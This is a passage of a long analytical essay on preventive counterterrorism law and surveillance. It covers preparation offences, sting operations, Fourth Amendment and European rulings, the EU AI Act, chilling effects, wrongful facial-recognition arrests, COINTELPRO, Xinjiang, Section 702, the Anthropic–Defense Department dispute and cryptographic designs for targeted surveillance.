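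Hall advised against widening the definition of terrorism, which he thinks is broad enough. He recommended a separate offence of planning a mass-casualty attack for any reason. Yvette Cooper, then home secretary, promised in July 2025 to "close the gap", according to the BBC's *New criminal offence to target violence-obsessed suspects earlier*. In May 2026, the UK government's *The King's Speech 2026* announced a National Security Bill in response to the Southport attack. Members of the House of Lords were still waiting for the bill at the end of June, according to Westminster Brief's *National Security (State Threats) Bill*. The Australian state of Queensland debated an offence of planning or preparing an attack likely to cause death or serious injury. Doolan (2026) calls this "proactive lawmaking" in *Fighting Antisemitism and Keeping Guns Out of the Hands of Terrorists*.

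An offence without the ideology requirement makes sense for weapons of mass destruction, because a pandemic would do the same harm whatever the attacker believed. But the requirement also helps police and juries screen cases, because it gives them something to look for, such as propaganda or contact with a group. Without it, a case may depend on violent talk, and Hall himself warns that "online rhetoric rarely reflects offline intentions".

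### When it is fair to punish preparation

In *Preventive Justice* (2014), the Oxford criminal lawyers Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner accept that a state has a duty to protect people from serious harm and need not wait for the harm to happen. Somebody who intends to kill and starts acting on that intention has already done wrong. But they argue that the state must also treat people as responsible agents who can decide not to go through with a crime, and should presume them harmless until it has good evidence otherwise.

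The case for punishment weakens as the conduct gets further from the harm, because someone at an early stage has more time to change his mind and what he has done so far looks more like what innocent people do. Ashworth and Zedner would therefore require clearer proof of a guilty intention for early acts, penalties in proportion to what the person has done, and the least restrictive measure that works. They are also wary of severe restrictions imposed through civil orders, which can amount to punishment without the protections of a criminal trial.

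Suppose a man has spent a year studying a dangerous virus and has legally bought a second-hand incubator and a centrifuge. He has no virus and has done nothing else.

If the police know only this, he has committed no crime under section 5, because nobody can prove what he intends. A student or an amateur biologist might have done the same. Whether he has committed an offence under section 58 would depend on what he had been reading. A virology textbook should be safe, but he would need to explain why he was reading instructions for spreading a virus through the air. On Ashworth and Zedner's principles he should not go to prison, and it is hard to see how a conviction for the reading alone could be fair.

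Now suppose the police find a diary in which he says he will release the virus in an airport to force a government to change its policy. His equipment and intention together are enough for an offence under section 5, which carries a maximum sentence of life. Ashworth and Zedner's principles would allow a conviction, since he has a clear intention and has acted on it. A very long sentence would be harder to justify under them, because he is months from being able to hurt anyone and might give up.

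A single release could kill millions, and the police may have no second chance once a suspect has the virus. This is a good argument for intervening early, but it does not make him any guiltier. The police could protect the public without a life sentence by taking his equipment, warning suppliers and laboratories, and watching him closely. If those measures would not be reliable enough, the state should defend locking him up as detention of a dangerous person rather than as punishment.

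The diary makes all the difference in this example, and most suspects do not leave one for the police to find.

### Stings and entrapment

American agents often obtain evidence of intent through sting operations. An informant or undercover agent meets a suspect, discusses an attack and may supply a fake bomb. If the suspect tries to set it off, a jury has little doubt that he intended to carry out an attack.

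A 2014 study by Human Rights Watch and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute found that nearly half of the more than 500 federal terrorism convictions since 2001 involved informants. In almost 30 per cent of all the convictions, the informant had played an active part in the plot. The study also found that no defendant in such a case had yet won by pleading entrapment. That defence fails if the jury decides that the defendant was disposed to commit the crime before the government approached him.

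Critics of sting operations complain that some of the people arrested would never have done anything by themselves. In 2009 the FBI arrested four men from Newburgh, New York, who had planted what they thought were bombs outside synagogues. An informant had designed much of the plot and offered their leader $250,000, and the FBI had provided the fake weapons. A judge sentenced all four to 25 years in prison. In 2023 the same judge ordered the release of three of them, writing that the government had been the real leader of the conspiracy.

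The government answers that a sting only gives people an opportunity, and that anyone willing to bomb a crowd might otherwise meet a real accomplice. This argument looks strongest in the case of Mohamed Mohamud, a 19-year-old who in 2010 dialled a number that he believed would set off a bomb at a crowded Christmas tree lighting in Portland, Oregon. Agents had told him that he could serve his cause in other ways, including prayer. The jury rejected his entrapment defence.

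Both sides can be right, because a person can be willing to carry out an attack but unable to do it. Mohamud had shown that he was willing, but not that he could have built a bomb or found someone to build it. A sting that hands a suspect a missile tests only his willingness. If a future technology let anyone kill on that scale with ordinary supplies, the objection that the suspect couldn't have acted alone would lose much of its force, since the agent would be giving him nothing he couldn't get himself, but the objection to offering a poor man a quarter of a million dollars would remain.

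### Detention without conviction

Detaining someone for what he might do is the most severe power, and democracies limit it tightly in peacetime. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain indefinitely detained foreign terrorism suspects whom it could neither prosecute nor deport. The House of Lords ruled against this in December 2004 by eight votes to one. Most of the judges accepted that there was a public emergency, but they held that detaining only foreigners was discriminatory and could not be strictly necessary, because British suspects who posed a similar threat remained free.

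The European Convention on Human Rights allows detention to stop someone committing a specific offence. In 2018 its court upheld the detention of Danish football fans for about eight hours to prevent a brawl, and indicated that such detention should normally last hours rather than days. Australian law goes somewhat further, letting police use preventive detention orders to hold a person without charge for up to 48 hours under federal law and up to 14 days under state laws. *Counter-Terrorism Legislation Amendment Bill 2026* (Leeser, 2026) describes a bill to extend the federal powers from December 2026 to December 2029.

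These powers fall far short of Bostrom's imagined rule of jailing anyone with a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. Detaining someone for a few hours can stop a brawl, but a person who knows how to make a weapon will still know how after release.

### American limits on gathering the warning

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. For decades, courts held that people lose its protection for information they give to a business, such as a bank. This rule, the third-party doctrine, would let the government collect without a warrant much of the information a surveillance system needs, but two Supreme Court cases have narrowed it.

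*Carpenter v. United States* concerned a string of robberies of electronics shops. Without a warrant, police obtained phone company records containing 12,898 location points for a suspect, Timothy Carpenter, over 127 days. The records placed his phone near four of the robberies, according to Constitutional Law Reporter's *SCOTUS Rules Police Need Warrant for Cell Phone Location Data*. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that obtaining seven days or more of such records was a search and generally required a warrant. People carry their phones everywhere, so the records can reveal nearly all their movements, including those of people nobody suspected at the time. The ruling did not cover security cameras, other business records that might reveal location, or collection for national security, as Justia's *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) notes. The national security exclusion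 matters for intelligence programmes such as Section 702.

In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the police started with no suspect. A man had robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000, and witnesses had seen him apparently talking on a phone. A magistrate issued a "geofence" warrant, which ordered Google to find every phone within 150 metres of the building during the hour around the robbery. Google gave the police anonymous data on 19 users. The police chose nine and got two hours of their movements, then chose three, including Okello Chatrie, and got their names.

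The court ruled six to three that this was a search, even though it covered only two hours and Chatrie had switched on Google's location service himself. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that even short periods can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. She saw a greater danger in the government being able to pick any hours it liked from a record of everybody's movements, which amounted to "a virtual panopticon". Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have treated the location data as Chatrie's personal property.

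The majority did not decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought it was invalid because the police had chosen which users to look at more closely without going back to a magistrate. The police initially wanted further data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. In 2024, a federal appeals court had held that the Fourth Amendment "categorically prohibited" geofence warrants, according to the digital rights group EFF. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says it remains unclear whether anyone can draft a valid one.

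Justice Samuel Alito's dissent argued that Chatrie had voluntarily given Google his location and that two hours of location data from around a public building revealed far less than months of tracking. He also called the decision pointless because the police had relied on a warrant in good faith, so Chatrie's conviction would almost certainly stand, and because Google has stored location histories on users' own devices since July 2025 and cannot search them there for the police. He is right about Google, but other apps still collect location data, and EFF notes that data brokers provide it to police.

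Both cases began after a robbery. Police trying to prevent an attack have no crime scene to draw a circle around, and would more likely want to know who has been searching for ways to grow a pathogen. Courts have not settled whether police need a warrant for that. Before *Chatrie*, Colorado's supreme court required a warrant to identify people by their search terms and Pennsylvania's did not, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. *Chatrie* favours Colorado's answer. It also preserves the exception for emergencies, so police who learn of an attack planned for that night may not have to wait for a warrant.

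### European limits

European judges have been more willing to accept bulk collection. After Edward Snowden's disclosures, Big Brother Watch and other groups challenged Britain's interception of internet traffic passing through undersea cables. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that bulk interception does not in itself violate the right to privacy. States may use it to look for threats they do not yet know about if "end-to-end" safeguards apply from first collection to final use.

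Britain's old system still failed the test. A minister, rather than an independent body, had authorised the interception. Warrant applications did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and analysts could search for a particular person without separate approval. By then, Britain had passed a new law requiring judges to approve the warrants as well. One member of the court, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, thought the ruling far too permissive and would have required reasonable suspicion.

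The European Union's AI Act regulates the software that might sort through such data. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits. An automated version of China's checklist for unmarried, unemployed and indebted people would clearly break this rule. But the police may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. A European force might also try to escape the ban by adjusting the system's results with its own intelligence, as Chicago's police did with their list, and arguing that the predictions were not based "solely" on profiling.

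The act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life, or a genuine and foreseeable terrorist attack
- finding suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

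National law must permit the use, and a judge or independent authority must approve it in advance, or within 24 hours in an emergency. London's police are outside the EU, but their present watchlists would not be allowed under these rules because they include people wanted for much less serious crimes than the rules require. The act does not ban searching recorded footage but classes it as high-risk, along with several other police uses of AI. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those for police systems until as late as December 2027.

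A much larger gap is the act's exemption for systems used exclusively for national security. An intelligence agency looking for someone building a biological weapon could therefore use software that an ordinary police force could not.

### What this means for monitoring everyone

Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would be illegal in the United States today. A compulsory camera and microphone in every home is a search of every home, and no warrant could authorise it, because a warrant needs probable cause and has to describe a particular place or person. Courts do allow some searches without suspicion, such as airport screening, and in 2000 the Supreme Court said that police could almost certainly set up a roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack. But the Panopticon, unlike such a roadblock, would be permanent, would not be limited to a particular threat, and would record people in their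 bedrooms.

Such surveillance would almost certainly violate European privacy law too. The AI Act is a weaker obstacle than it might seem, because software that recognises someone assembling a bomb observes an act rather than predicting one from a profile. The main objection in Europe would be to the recording itself. Designs for cryptographic warrants are meant to reduce that objection by hiding the data until a judge approves a search.

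With a warrant, police in both places can do to one suspect much of what the Panopticon would do to everyone. They can track a phone, read messages, search a home and hide a microphone in it. Some of the cheaper parts of universal monitoring do not need a warrant. Sellers can report suspicious purchases, AI companies can choose to refer users, and American police can generally use street cameras and number-plate readers, although networks that record almost every journey could be challenged under *Chatrie*.

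These rules therefore leave room for targeted surveillance, which may be enough if few people are able to cause a catastrophe. They rule out the continuous monitoring of private life that Bostrom thinks the worst cases would require. An American government would need a constitutional amendment or a very different Supreme Court to introduce it. Britain's protection is weaker, because its courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament. When the Law Lords ruled against indefinite detention in 2004, the prisoners stayed locked up until Parliament replaced the law three months later.

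## Harm to innocent people and abuse by officials

Police can follow every rule on searches and still harm people who have done nothing wrong. Some people give up lawful reading, speech or association because they think someone is watching, which is known as a chilling effect. Others go to jail because software wrongly matched them to somebody else. The worst harm comes when officials use powers meant to stop dangerous people against their own opponents or a whole minority group.

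### Chilling effects

Chilling effects are hard to measure because they consist of things people don't do. Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 gave researchers a rare chance to measure them, because millions of people learned at about the same time that the NSA might be recording what they did online.

The legal scholar Jonathon Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), examined traffic to Wikipedia articles on 48 topics that the US Department of Homeland Security tracks on social media, such as al-Qaeda and jihad. In the 16 months before Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance, monthly views rose from 2.2 million to 3 million. Afterwards they fell below 2 million, according to The Next Web (2016).

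Penney fitted one trend line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after, then measured the gap between them at that point. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017) reports that he found an immediate drop of more than 30 per cent. He ran the same analysis on Wikipedia's overall traffic to check whether people were just using the site less.

His study had no comparison group of readers who had not heard the news, so something else may have caused part of the drop. An article reposted by Strategic Study India (2016) suggests that stories about the NSA distracted people from terrorism, though months of news about counterterrorism might equally have made them more curious about it. Some readers may also have moved from computers to phones, and Wikipedia did not yet count views from the two together, but a gradual move would not explain a sudden drop.

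Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, had a better comparison. They used Google data on 282 search terms in 11 countries and had people rate how sensitive each term was, so they could compare terms that might get someone into trouble with harmless ones over the same months. Searches for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10 per cent. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called reports that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words a "wild exaggeration", but accepted that there was a small but definite change in the United States.

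Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that news of surveillance changed what some people read and searched for, but much weaker evidence of how long the effect lasted or how much it mattered. An idly curious reader who skips an article on jihad loses little, while a journalist or a worried parent might lose a lot, and page-view counts cannot distinguish between them.

The NSA had been collecting data for years before the public learned of it in June 2013, and people changed their behaviour only when they found out. Secret surveillance therefore inhibits few people until somebody exposes it. A system like the High-tech Panopticon, in which everyone would wear a surveillance device around the neck, would presumably change behaviour much more than a news story about the NSA.

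Newer work has done more to explain chilling effects than to measure them. In a 2025 book, Penney argues that people who feel watched avoid anything that might be illegal and also conform to what they think others expect. Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025) built a mathematical model of a repressive state in which each person weighs the wish to dissent against the risk of punishment. How quickly the government can silence people depends heavily on how willing they are to speak out at the start. The model includes no data on how people in democracies behave.

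### The Stasi's informers

The best evidence of lasting harm comes from East Germany, where by the late 1980s roughly one person in 100 was secretly informing for the Stasi, the state security service. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) asked whether places with more informers were still worse off after reunification.

The researchers compared neighbouring counties on either side of East Germany's district borders. A simple comparison of all counties would be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that were already poor or rebellious. Each district had its own Stasi office, and some offices recruited much more heavily than others, so the number of informers could change abruptly at a border even between counties that were otherwise alike. The researchers also predicted each county's informer numbers from those in the rest of its district, so that the county's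 own peculiarities would not distort the result.

People in East German counties with more informers trusted other people and institutions less after reunification. They also earned less, were more often unemployed and were less likely to be self-employed. East Germany abolished the districts in 1990, so later district policies cannot explain these differences, but other things the districts did before then might explain some of them.

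This is stronger causal evidence than the internet studies provide. But it concerns a dictatorship that ruined people's careers and imprisoned them for dissent, so nobody can separate the effect of the surveillance from that of the punishment. The informers were colleagues, friends and sometimes spouses, and finding out that a friend has betrayed you probably damages trust more than a camera does. A state that pressed people to report each other could therefore lose some of the tips from friends and family that have exposed so many plots.

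### Mistaken arrests

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on his lawn, in front of his wife and daughters, for stealing watches from a shop, a crime he had not committed. Software had matched a blurry image from the shop's security camera to an old driving licence photo of him. The police had then shown a set of photos to a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft, and she picked out Williams. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

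His case shows how a witness identification can fail as a second check. The software finds the person in the database who looks most like the thief, so a witness is likely to choose the same person. If a database contains 10 million photos and the software wrongly matches one innocent face in a million, a search will produce about ten innocent lookalikes. If the thief is not in the database, none of the matches will be correct.

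The Washington Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by January 2025. The true number is probably higher, because police often do not tell defendants that they used facial recognition. Most of the people in the known cases are black. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match, or on a match followed by a photo line-up, without independent evidence.

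Error rates in facial recognition can differ greatly between racial groups. The US standards agency NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms in 2019 and found that many wrongly matched black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, although some of the most accurate showed little difference. In 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested software that police use to search their national database. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false match 0.04 per cent of the time for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for black people.

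British police reduced these errors for a time by requiring a closer match. According to The Guardian, the share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained about losing leads, and police chiefs reversed the change. The chiefs faced the same trade-off between missed leads and false alarms as an agency choosing a threshold for flagging plotters, except that most of the false alarms would fall on minorities.

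### COINTELPRO and mission creep

In 1956 the FBI began a secret programme called COINTELPRO to disrupt the Communist Party of the United States, which had ties to the Soviet Union. Over the next 12 years the bureau extended it to socialists, the Ku Klux Klan, black nationalists and student protesters. Agents spread false rumours, tried to get people fired and sent anonymous letters to break up marriages.

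The FBI's surveillance of Martin Luther King expanded beyond its original purpose. The bureau suspected one of his advisers of being a communist, and in 1963 it got permission to tap King's phones. It found no evidence that communists controlled him, but its microphones in his hotel rooms picked up evidence of affairs. In November 1964 the bureau sent him recordings with an anonymous letter that he took as an invitation to kill himself.

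No outside body supervised COINTELPRO. It ended in 1971 after activists burgled an FBI office in Pennsylvania and gave stolen files to newspapers. A Senate committee later found that the bureau had approved more than 2,000 separate operations, and called the programme "a sophisticated vigilante operation". According to the committee, FBI officials thought they could prevent violence by stopping dangerous groups from growing.

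Mission creep is the use of a power for purposes beyond the one that justified it. It can happen without malice, because once a state has paid for a system, applying it to another problem costs very little, and the official who does so often has a good reason. Singapore's ministers promised in 2020 that data from a Covid contact-tracing app would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021 the government admitted that police could also obtain the data and had used it in a murder investigation.

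In 2008, council officials in the English town of Poole followed a family for three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. The council used a surveillance law that ministers had defended as a way to fight terrorism and serious crime. A tribunal ruled the operation unlawful, and Parliament later required councils to get a magistrate's approval for such surveillance. Singapore passed a law limiting police use of its COVID-19 contact-tracing data to seven kinds of serious crime. Courts and legislatures can therefore sometimes reverse mission creep, at least when they can find out about it.

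The temptation would be much greater with universal monitoring, because the savings Bostrom expects from the Panopticon depend on mission creep from the start.

### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

China's government built the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to predict threats in Xinjiang, a region whose Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities it regards as a source of terrorism. The system combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits. It flags people as suspicious and sends officers to investigate them.

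In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a copy of the mobile app that officers used. The app targeted conduct that was ordinary and mostly legal. Its signs of suspicious behaviour included using too much electricity, avoiding the front door, not socialising with neighbours and collecting money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". It also prompted officers to check people's phones for dozens of communication tools, including WhatsApp.

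Leaked government documents show that in one week of June 2017, a surveillance platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two thirds, to camps for "education and training" and criminally detained another 706. Even if 244 of the people flagged had been plotting attacks, an extraordinary number for a single week, 99 per cent of the flags would have been false.

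The officials' incentives help explain this. They risked punishment for missing a plotter but had little to fear from detaining an innocent person, which encouraged them to act on weak evidence. Detainees could not challenge the evidence before an independent court.

The Chinese government replies that it faced real terrorism, which is true. In 2014, attackers with knives killed 31 people at a railway station in Kunming. The government also says that there have been no terrorist attacks in Xinjiang since 2017. But outside estimates put the number of detainees at around a million, perhaps a tenth of the region's Muslims. Detaining a tenth of them at random would also catch about a tenth of the plotters, so a fall in attacks does not show that the platform could identify dangerous people.

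### Section 702

The US Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978, largely because of abuses like COINTELPRO. It generally requires intelligence agencies to get a court order for each person they spy on inside the United States. Section 702, added in 2008, relaxed this requirement for foreigners abroad who use American phone and internet companies.

Under Section 702 of FISA, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send their surveillance procedures to a secret court each year. If the court approves them, agencies can choose targets for up to a year and order companies to hand over the targets' messages without a judge reviewing each name. A target must be a foreigner whom the agency reasonably believes is abroad. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

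The programme targets foreigners, but if an American emails a target, the agency gets the American's message too. These messages go into a database that FBI staff can search by an American's name or email address without a warrant.

Section 702 has a better record against terrorism than the bulk phone records programme. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board counted about 30 cases in which Section 702 first revealed an unknown terrorist or plot. The government now says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from the programme, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). That figure does not show how many attacks the programme prevented.

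The FBI is supposed to search for an American only if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. A court opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper searches. Staff looked up 133 people arrested in connection with the protests over the killing of George Floyd, as well as people suspected of involvement in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. One analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, saying that foreigners might be trying to influence it. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had strong enough foreign ties to justify a search.

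Many of these searches were careless rather than malicious. The FBI's software used to include the Section 702 database automatically unless staff opted out. In 2021 and 2022 the bureau made staff opt in, required them to write down a reason and had lawyers approve large batches of searches.

| Year | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | About 3 million |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
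| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

One hacking investigation accounted for nearly two thirds of the 2021 total, so the fall since then exaggerates the improvement. Even so, most of the fall came before Congress reformed the law in April 2024. The new law made the FBI's approval rules permanent, banned most searches that look only for evidence of ordinary crime, and required senior approval to search for politicians and journalists. It also widened the programme by adding drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence. An amendment to require a warrant failed in the House of Representatives, 212 to 212.

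Supporters of a warrant say FBI staff should not approve searches of Americans' private messages themselves. Opponents reply that officials often need to search early, before they have the probable cause a warrant requires. A narrower rule could require a warrant only to read what a search finds. In 2023 the oversight board reported that FBI staff opened messages after fewer than 2 per cent of searches. If that were still true, judges would consider only about 150 applications a year, though the share has probably risen now that staff search more selectively.

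The 2024 law extended Section 702 for two years. In spring 2026, Congress passed short extensions and seemed close to a three-year deal without a warrant requirement. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had supported the programme feared he would misuse it and refused to renew it while he had the job. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June.

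Collection continued anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the law keeps existing court orders in force until they expire, and that the court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March. Companies that refuse to cooperate risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to Michigan Public. The current authority expires on 17 March 2027. After that, agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target was working for a foreign power. They could hardly provide that evidence for 350,000 people.

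In November 2026, three senior officials asked Congress to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets. More than 25 civil society groups oppose this and want a warrant requirement. Senator Ron Wyden, a longstanding critic of the programme, said in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) that he had never felt so close to real reform. Congress had not decided by early December.

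### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The FBI needs people to read what its searches find, which limits how many Americans it can watch closely. AI could remove much of that limit. In 2026, this possibility led to a legal battle between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and now calls itself the Department of War.

The department had used Anthropic's model Claude since late 2024, under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to all except those two. According to a federal court order reproduced in *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met the company on 24 February 2026 and gave it three days to drop the exceptions. He said that if Anthropic refused, the department would label it a "supply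 chain risk" and might use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude.

Anthropic's chief executive refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he supported lawful foreign intelligence work. He objected that American agencies can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

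The department said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). It mainly objected to a private company deciding what the military may do. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and commanders need to know that their software will carry out lawful orders.

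The two sides partly meant different things by "mass surveillance". The department is right that the law already forbids reading everybody's messages without a warrant. But using AI to analyse data that an agency has bought may often be legal, and a contract for all lawful uses would then allow it.

On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. In March, Hegseth's department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws meant to protect government systems from sabotage. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, which have disagreed.

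Judge Rita Lin, in California, blocked the government's measures against Anthropic in March and ruled against them on 27 August. She had stressed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude whenever it liked. But it could not punish a company for criticising it. She found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

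On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority said the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The majority also held that the law applied to a supplier's conduct, whatever its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deceptive saboteurs and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its terms. CCIA, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling lets the government use the law to coerce suppliers.

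Both rulings stand for now. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to agree. If Lin is right, the government used a power meant for foreign sabotage against an American critic, which is another case of mission creep. If the appeals court is right, a company that refuses to help with surveillance can lose government business well beyond the contract in dispute.

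A company's refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance is a weak safeguard. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department of Defense within hours of Anthropic's punishment. Altman said that this agreement also prohibited such surveillance, but a later contract or another supplier might not. The Electronic Frontier Foundation supported Anthropic in court, but its article *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia, 2026) argues that people's protection from surveillance should not depend on such contracts. Congress could provide firmer protection by restricting what agencies may buy.

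### What defenders reply

Defenders of surveillance point out that official audits uncovered many of these abuses. The public knows about the 19,000 campaign donors because the FBI logged its searches, Justice Department lawyers checked them and reported the violations to a court, and the government released the court's opinion. The FBI changed its software, and its searches for Americans fell sharply. COINTELPRO had no such checks and lasted 15 years. The most damning evidence of abuse in Xinjiang came from leaks, since no Chinese court or legislature would have published it.

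Audits help, but they cover only what the logs record. In 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general described a tool that let FBI staff filter for particular people's messages without the bureau counting this as a search. Presidents can also weaken the auditors. In January 2025, Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it with too few members to do much of its work.

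Defenders also argue that insecurity destroys freedom. A murdered person has no liberty, and frightened people avoid trains, flights and crowds. Attacks also lead governments to take new powers. Six weeks after 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which the NSA later used to justify collecting phone records in bulk. People who care about privacy therefore have a reason to want the next attack stopped.

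That argument can justify only surveillance that works. The phone records programme intruded on nearly everyone for no identifiable gain in safety. Section 702 surveillance has exposed real plots, and its critics mostly want to restrict searches for Americans rather than end the programme. If a system could reliably prevent attacks that kill millions, a 30 per cent drop in visits to some Wikipedia articles would matter little by comparison. But a government like Xinjiang's could use the same system to imprison millions of innocent people, and perhaps to make itself impossible to remove.

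## Surveillance designed to reveal less

A sniffer dog can reveal that a suitcase contains explosives without revealing what else the owner packed. Some researchers hope that police could get warnings about dangerous people in a similar way, learning the one fact they need and little else. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues call this aim "structured transparency" in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). The system's designers first decide who should learn what, when, and what they may do with it. The system then enforces those decisions, as far as possible by technical means.

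Ordinary surveillance reveals too much partly because facts come in bundles. Footage that shows whether a suspect was at a station also shows everyone else who was there, and anyone who gets a copy can use it for something else. A government can appoint an overseer to prevent this, but the overseer has to see the data too and could also misuse it. Trask and colleagues think that cryptography can do a great deal about bundling and oversight, but accept that nobody can completely solve the problem of copying. In their scheme, a complete design has to:

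- hide the data from whoever processes it (input privacy)
- prevent anyone from working backwards from the result to the data (output privacy)
- prove that the data came from a trusted source (input verification)
- prove that the processing followed the rules (output verification)
- control who can change the rules (flow governance).

DNA screening already uses some of these ideas. A free system called SecureDNA checks orders against a database of dangerous sequences. Its cryptography hides the order from the people who run the database, and hides the database from the company making the DNA.

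### Finding one phone among 150,000

Two men known as the High Country Bandits robbed 16 rural banks in Arizona and Colorado. After a witness saw one of them using a phone near a robbery, the FBI obtained "tower dumps", which list every phone that connected to a nearby cell tower around a given time. HuffPost's *Is Data Hoarding Necessary for Lawful Surveillance?* explains that the dumps from three robberies contained about 150,000 numbers. Only one number appeared in all three, and it belonged to a phone one of the robbers had carried. The FBI had acquired the numbers of nearly 150,000 other people who had merely been in the area, and the public doesn't know whether the FBI kept them.

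Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014), in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, proposed a way to get the one number without the others. Their protocol combines two kinds of encryption. ElGamal encryption adds randomness, so encrypting the same phone number twice gives two different results and nobody can see that they match. Pohlig–Hellman encryption always gives the same result for the same number and key. The protocol replaces one with the other without exposing any phone numbers along the way. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, describe these steps:

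1. A repository stores the lists of phone numbers, encrypted with the ElGamal keys of several agencies, so no agency can read them alone.
2. The agencies agree on which lists to compare, and each creates a temporary Pohlig–Hellman key.
3. One agency removes its ElGamal layer from every entry, adds a Pohlig–Hellman layer and passes the entries to the next agency, which does the same.
4. Once every agency has done this, only Pohlig–Hellman encryption remains. Matching phone numbers now look identical, so the agencies can see how many entries appear on all the lists.
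5. If there are too many matches, any agency can delete its temporary key, and nobody learns any of the numbers. Otherwise the agencies decrypt the matching entries and leave the rest encrypted.

Pohlig–Hellman encryption raises a phone number *m* to a secret power *k*, using arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number. With three agencies, each entry becomes *m*^(k₁ × k₂ × k₃). The order of the keys doesn't matter, two encrypted entries match only if the phone numbers match, and recovering *m* takes all three keys. ElGamal encryption multiplies *m* by a random mask. Raising the masked number to the power *k* raises the number and the mask to that power separately, so an agency can add its new layer while the other agencies' masks are still in place.

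In the bandits' case, the police would have learned the one matching phone number and none of the other 149,999. In the version HuffPost describes, an agency requests the warrant, a judge signs it, and a body answering to Congress counts it in public statistics, so all three branches of government have to cooperate. The judge can also limit how many numbers the search may reveal. If the three robberies had coincided with three Justin Bieber concerts, the lists might have had thousands of fans in common, and the search would have stopped without identifying any of them.

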